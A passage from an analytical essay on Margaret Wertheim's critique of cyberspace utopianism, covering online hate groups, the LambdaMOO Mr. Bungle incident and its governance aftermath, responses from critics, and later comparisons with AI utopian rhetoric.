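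The Metanexus reviewer found the charge of imperialism the weakest argument in Wertheim's chapter and called it "utterly unacceptable". The reviewer argued that people in former colonies would only lose by shutting out knowledge because it came from the West, and that they were already using the internet to answer back, with hundreds of postings every day about Western exploitation and Western misrepresentation of other cultures. The reviewer was right about this, and Sardar is a small example, since he now publishes his essay free on his own website.

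But much of what Sardar said could be true even though people were able to answer back. The postings came from people who could afford a connection, and they travelled over equipment that large companies owned. Wertheim borrows his line about corporations trading "gigabytes of information about money and death", and the reviewer doesn't answer that part of the complaint. The argument about ownership is much stronger than the one about museums, because it would apply even to a network full of non-Western voices.

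### Neo-Nazis and the coffeehouse

Unlike John's heavenly city, which kept out murderers and liars, cyberspace excluded nobody. Wertheim wrote that neo-Nazi and skinhead sites had multiplied on the web in the few years before her book, and that Usenet made it easier for racists to spread their message. She described cyberspace as a place people had made themselves, where "the vilest sides of human behavior" could flourish (Virago edition, p. 296).

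Nobody seriously disputed that these hate sites existed, but people disagreed about how much they mattered. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that monitors antisemitism, had described sites run by well-known bigots, Holocaust deniers posing as scholars, and newcomers who belonged to no group in ADL's *Web of Hate* (1996). In Salon's *The education of Alice* (1999), Rabbi Abraham Cooper of the Simon Wiesenthal Center counted more than 1,400 sites, though his total covered violence and bomb-making instructions as well as racist propaganda. Salon's *The Web can't make racists* (1999), a reply published the next day, pointed out that many hate sites were barren pages on free services and that nearly all of their "millions" of visitors were only potential ones.

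In 2001 a Harvard law librarian who followed these groups was similarly unimpressed. The former Klansman David Duke had predicted that the internet would bring about a white revolution, but in the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Harvard Law School Librarian Discusses Cyberhate* the librarian said that Klan and neo-Nazi members had not come to feel that the sites were communities. That judgement covered the web's first few years, and the groups may have become better at holding their members since.

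Usenet is better evidence than web pages of who was welcome. Its groups were open to everyone and people argued in them, whereas a web page makes nobody feel unwelcome if nobody visits it. The Irish Times' *Fear and loathing in cyberspace* described racist groups that looked like battle zones because so many other users came to challenge them, which is roughly what defenders of free speech hoped for. But recruiters could avoid the argument by asking sympathisers to e-mail them, as "Jason" did when he was looking for members for a skinhead group. Anyone who agreed with him could then continue the conversation where no critic would see it.

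Wertheim saw a danger even in places founded with good intentions. She borrowed the scholar Brian Connery's argument that the history of the coffeehouse "holds a potential warning" for people who expected the internet to produce utopian conversation (Virago edition, p. 289). Coffeehouses were supposed to let people talk without regard to rank, but hierarchies soon formed and the coffeehouses became exclusive. The example was well chosen because Rheingold had used the café as one of his models for online community.

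The comparison fits much of what happened online. The people who programmed a MUD were called "wizards" or "gods", and most players had to live in the world those programmers had designed. In Selfe and Meyer's mailing list, offline rank persisted even when names were removed. Herring adds that the people who ran the computers behind discussion groups were mostly men and had more power than those who only posted.

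But almost anyone with a connection could start a discussion group, whereas people who disliked a coffeehouse needed money and premises to open another. Women founded many groups, including a long-running mailing list on women's studies. Travers hoped members of such groups would go on to change how people behaved in the larger public forums, instead of just sheltering from them. They had a fair amount of freedom to try because, as Herring notes, the men who ran the computers often left the content alone.

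## What kind of online community did she think possible, and how have others answered her?

Despite the abuse, Wertheim still had some hope for online community. According to Metanexus, she wanted to end the book on a note "less Christocentric, less Eurocentric, and more universal" (Norton edition, p. 299), and in its last pages she shifted her subject from heaven to networks. The reader's summary of *Cyber-Utopia* quotes her as hoping that the "inherently relational aspect of cyberspace" could serve as a metaphor for building better communities (Virago edition, p. 298).

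### Community as upkeep

Wertheim writes that the strength of cyberspace depends on "the maintenance of good connections" and calls this a good metaphor for human communities (Norton edition, p. 303). On the next page she adds that any community sharing a "world" is "necessarily bound into a network of responsibility". Her ending restores the "reciprocal responsibilities" that, in a passage Edwards quotes, she had found missing from cyber-religiosity.

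Wertheim calls the worlds people share "communal projects requiring ongoing communal responsibility" (Virago edition, p. 302). On her view, the members never finish this work, and no technology does it for them. Barlow, by contrast, had expected good conduct to emerge if governments left users alone. Talbott's *Networks and Communities* (1995) had made a complaint similar to Wertheim's. He wrote that people who lack community seize on glimpses of it, much as a starving man finds food where the well fed see only garbage. But a starving man doesn't pretend he is eating a banquet, and Talbott thought many people expected the network to produce one by magic.

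The word "good" causes trouble in Wertheim's metaphor, because a good connection between computers is one that carries data reliably, whatever the data are. Two skinheads who e-mail each other every day have an excellent connection in this sense. A reader who commented on Slashdot's *Review:The Pearly Gates of Cyberspace* asked, "If I ping your IP address have we made a cosmic connection?" (To ping a computer is to send it a signal and see whether it answers.) A network can illustrate that communities need upkeep, but it can't supply Wertheim's idea of how people should treat each other.

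The Metanexus reviewer doubted that anyone needed cyberspace to learn about responsibility, and thought the internet had mostly shown how much room it gives to bigots, hackers and mischief-makers. Villagers did know about mutual responsibility long before computers. But Wertheim's example still has some use, because players in a MUD can see that they made the place, while people born into a town easily take its institutions for granted.

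She then extends the point to space in general, claiming that "all spaces are necessarily the productions of specific communities" (Norton edition, p. 307), though she denies that this makes astronomical space imaginary. Her view of community would be stronger without this extension, because players make a MUD and can remake it if they don't like it, whereas astronomers describe the space between the stars but didn't make it.

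### The assault in LambdaMOO

Wertheim says much less about what a community should do with a member who accepts no responsibility at all. The best-known evidence comes from LambdaMOO, a MUD that Pavel Curtis, a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, opened in 1990. The summary of "Cyber-Utopia" doesn't mention LambdaMOO, but other people's evidence about it is a good test of her claim. The New Inquiry describes LambdaMOO as "a community of believers" whose population reached 10,000.

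The journalist Julian Dibbell reported the assault in The Village Voice in December 1993 and retold it at greater length in *My Tiny Life* (Dibbell, 1998). One night in March 1993, a player whose character was a clown called Mr. Bungle entered LambdaMOO's crowded living room and used a "voodoo doll", a small program that let him attribute actions to other people's characters. Everyone in the room read text in which two characters, legba and Starsinger, performed sexual acts that their players had not typed and could not prevent. When others threw him out, he carried on from another room, and the descriptions grew more violent. He stopped only when an experienced player trapped him in a virtual cage.

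Nobody had touched the players' bodies, but the woman behind legba later told Dibbell that she was in tears as she wrote about the attack the next day. *Kate M’s Annotation* quotes the request legba posted on the second evening: "I am requesting that Mr. Bungle be toaded". In older games, a wizard toaded a player by changing the character's description to that of a toad. In LambdaMOO, toading meant deleting the character and closing the account.

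Only wizards could do this, and a few months earlier Curtis had announced that they would stop settling disputes between players and act only as technicians. The members therefore had to decide who could punish anyone. Some argued that Mr. Bungle had broken no rule, because LambdaMOO had no rule against rape or much else, and that the members should write some laws first. Others wanted the wizards to take charge again. A third group thought offensive players were as inevitable as noise on a telephone line, and that people should protect themselves with software, such as the command that hid another player's messages. That command was poor protection against a voodoo doll, because a victim who used it would be the only person in the room who couldn't see what her character seemed to be doing.

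About thirty people met online to settle the matter and argued for nearly three hours. Mr. Bungle turned up and told them that the episode had no consequence for his real life. The meeting ended without a decision, and afterwards a wizard who had listened to the end of it deleted Mr. Bungle on his own authority.

When Curtis returned from a business trip, he set up a system of petitions and ballots. A player could propose any measure that needed a wizard's powers and collect signatures for it. The wizards checked that they could carry it out, and the members then voted. If at least twice as many voted for it as against, the wizards had to act. Within months the members had voted in a command for ejecting disruptive guests, and players could take complaints against each other to an arbitrator, who could order punishments up to toading.

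The new system worked only in part. Mr. Bungle's account was gone, but its user soon came back as a character called Dr. Jest. In May 1996, after leaving social decisions to members for about three and a half years, LambdaMOO's wizards announced that they would again make such decisions when they saw fit. They said that nobody could draw a clear line between technical and social questions, and that they were tired of being harassed whenever they failed to draw one.

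The case supports Wertheim's main claim quite well. The same software that let people build a shared house also let one of them abuse the others, and things improved only when members spent a lot of time arguing, drafting and voting. The case is also a problem for Barlow's argument that force needs a body to act on. LambdaMOO's wizards could coerce people without touching their bodies, although the offender got around this by opening another account.

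But "communal responsibility" is a generous description of what happened. One wizard carried out the punishment, another introduced democracy without asking for a vote, and the wizards as a group later took back much of their power. Wertheim needs to say more about who controls the machine, and to explain why someone like Mr. Bungle should feel bound by a world he can leave and re-enter at will. Still, the players didn't lose all their optimism. The New Inquiry quotes legba in 1994 describing life there as "a world of pure communication, where looks don't matter".

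Barlow had already raised the problem of leaving in a 1995 essay, whose German version is *Gibt es einen Ort im Cyberspace?* He says that he grew up in a real community in Wyoming and went online in search of human community. He doubted that the network had what held his home town together, which was shared hardship and, in part, the lack of anywhere else to go. This is a better account of mutual obligation than anything in his Declaration a year later. It also raises a problem for Wertheim, because her metaphor explains why connections need maintenance but gives people no reason to maintain them when they lose nothing by dropping them.

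### Replies to Wertheim

McKenzie Wark, a media scholar who appeared with Wertheim at Sydney Town Hall in 1999, thought she was right to be sceptical of the transcendent claims for cyberspace. But in *From Plato to Porno*, Wark (1999) also wrote that many people did not want cyberspace to be an escape from this world: "For a lot of us it is an extension of it". Wark gave the example of the audience at the Sydney Writers' Festival, who had come to a public meeting to see people they first knew through radio, newspapers or the internet. Wark also called for a second history, of thinkers who affirmed this world, from pagans before Plato to Spinoza and Nietzsche, and suggested reading Gibson in that light.

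Wark is surely right about ordinary users. Most people who e-mailed a cousin or argued about films on Usenet did not want to leave their bodies behind. This limits what Wertheim's comparison with heaven can explain, but it barely weakens her ending, which is also about relationships between people who still live in the world.

Jon Katz made a similar case on Slashdot, more sentimentally. He called the book "much too cold" and found the spiritual side of the internet in what people did for each other. He mentioned members of SeniorNet, an online service for the elderly, who said goodbye to their friends before they died, and scholars who hurried to help a distant colleague. These are good examples of the maintenance Wertheim recommends, though Katz offered them as a correction to her.

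Andrew Leonard, reviewing the book for The New York Times in April 1999, called Wertheim's thesis "ambitious and fascinating" but thought she ended up losing faith in cyberspace as a spiritual realm. Britt-Elvira Ruitenberg read her more accurately in "The Lost Dream of the Virtual Paradise" (2020), taking her purpose to be challenging cyber-spiritualism. Wertheim never had the faith Leonard thought she lost, but his impression is easy to understand. She spends many pages explaining why cyberspace resembles soul-space, and a reader who mistakes the explanation for an endorsement will naturally see the last chapters as a retreat.

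Other readers had doubts about Wertheim's hope. Tofts said in 1999 that people were still waiting to see whether cyberspace would help anyone build better communities. The reader who summarised "Cyber-Utopia" in 2010 shared the hope but feared that online company would give people an excuse to neglect the places where they lived, since visiting Second Life, a virtual world popular at the time, was so much easier than repairing a neighbourhood. Her worry depends on people having a fixed amount of effort for community, so that any effort they put in online is taken from the places where they live. Wark's festival audience is a small reason to think that one kind of contact can lead to the other.

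Scaruffi (2015), in *Margaret Wertheim*, wrote more bluntly that the last chapter was already outdated in 1999. That is fair to its discussion of MUDs and coffeehouses, which describes an internet few people now use, but less fair to its argument about upkeep. Large platforms employ thousands of people to remove abusive posts, which they would hardly do if users kept order themselves.

### What the optimists said later

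Barlow never withdrew the Declaration. He told Wired in 2016 that he still believed cyberspace was naturally immune to sovereignty. He also came to describe the Declaration as a tactic. In a remark that the EFF published after his death in 2018, he said he had predicted utopia in the hope of giving liberty "a running start" before technology made total surveillance easy. His doubts from 1995 make this explanation fairly believable, although it sounds convenient after the event. If it is true, anyone who took the Declaration as a forecast was relying on something he had written partly to inspire.

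Stevenson defends this use of utopian writing in Di Salvo's interview with him, *A state of independence from The internet*. He thinks such myths are unavoidable, and that critics should understand their attraction and "even their utility". The Declaration made people feel part of a larger group standing up to the state. But he says the hackers Barlow spoke for grew up to run some of the world's most powerful companies, so people now need a declaration of social responsibilities from them. Di Salvo quotes the critic Evgeny Morozov, who asks of Barlow's independent cyberspace, "Who would take out the trash?" Morozov thinks that without strong public institutions, companies did as they liked and mostly pretended the problems didn't exist. This also shows the limits of Wertheim's advice. LambdaMOO's members could at least pass a measure that bound the wizards for a while, whereas the users of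 a commercial platform can complain or leave.

In the revised edition of *The Virtual Community* (2000), Rheingold wrote that he could have saved everyone a decade of debate by calling these groups "online social networks" instead of communities. The newer term implies less, because people can belong to a network without much loyalty to it, and it is close to Wertheim's own description of cyberspace as relationships. By the time of *Net Smart* (2012), he too was treating a good online life as something people have to work at. He argued that the effects of digital media depend a good deal on what people know how to do, and he tried to teach skills such as managing attention and recognising false information.

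Ethan Zuckerman made the most practical defence of utopian hopes in *Rewire* (2013). He co-founded Global Voices, a website whose volunteers report on and translate online writing from many countries. He conceded that connecting people does not by itself make them understand each other, since most still pay attention to their own country and to people like themselves. He still thought the hope of wider understanding was worth keeping as a guide for builders, because it gave them reasons to pay for translation, support people who can explain one culture to another, and design tools that lead readers to subjects they would not have searched for. Zuckerman and Wertheim agree that the network alone is not enough. He is more useful on what else is needed, because he names specific work such as translation, while "good connections" could mean almost anything.

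### Later comparisons with AI

Some recent writers have made comparisons like Wertheim's about artificial intelligence without citing her. USC's *Cybernetic Utopias*, a course text from 2025, traces present hopes for unregulated AI to the internet rhetoric of the 1990s. It likens how OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talks about artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most mental tasks) to how Barlow talked about cyberspace. The tone is similar, but Barlow told governments to stay away, while Altman asked the US Senate in 2023 to license the most powerful models. Labowe-Stoll's essay for Arc, *The Deep Spiritual History of AI*, goes further and presents the whole field as heir to a religious wish to escape the body and death. She quotes Benedikt and Heim, two writers on cyberspace whom Wertheim also used. Her best evidence comes from people who spoke openly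 of such an escape, such as Minsky, who asked whether humans should "roboticize ourselves and stop dying". She is less convincing when she counts avowed atheists as further proof. She argues that the structure of religion persists in their work after the belief has gone, but it is hard to see what evidence could count against that claim.
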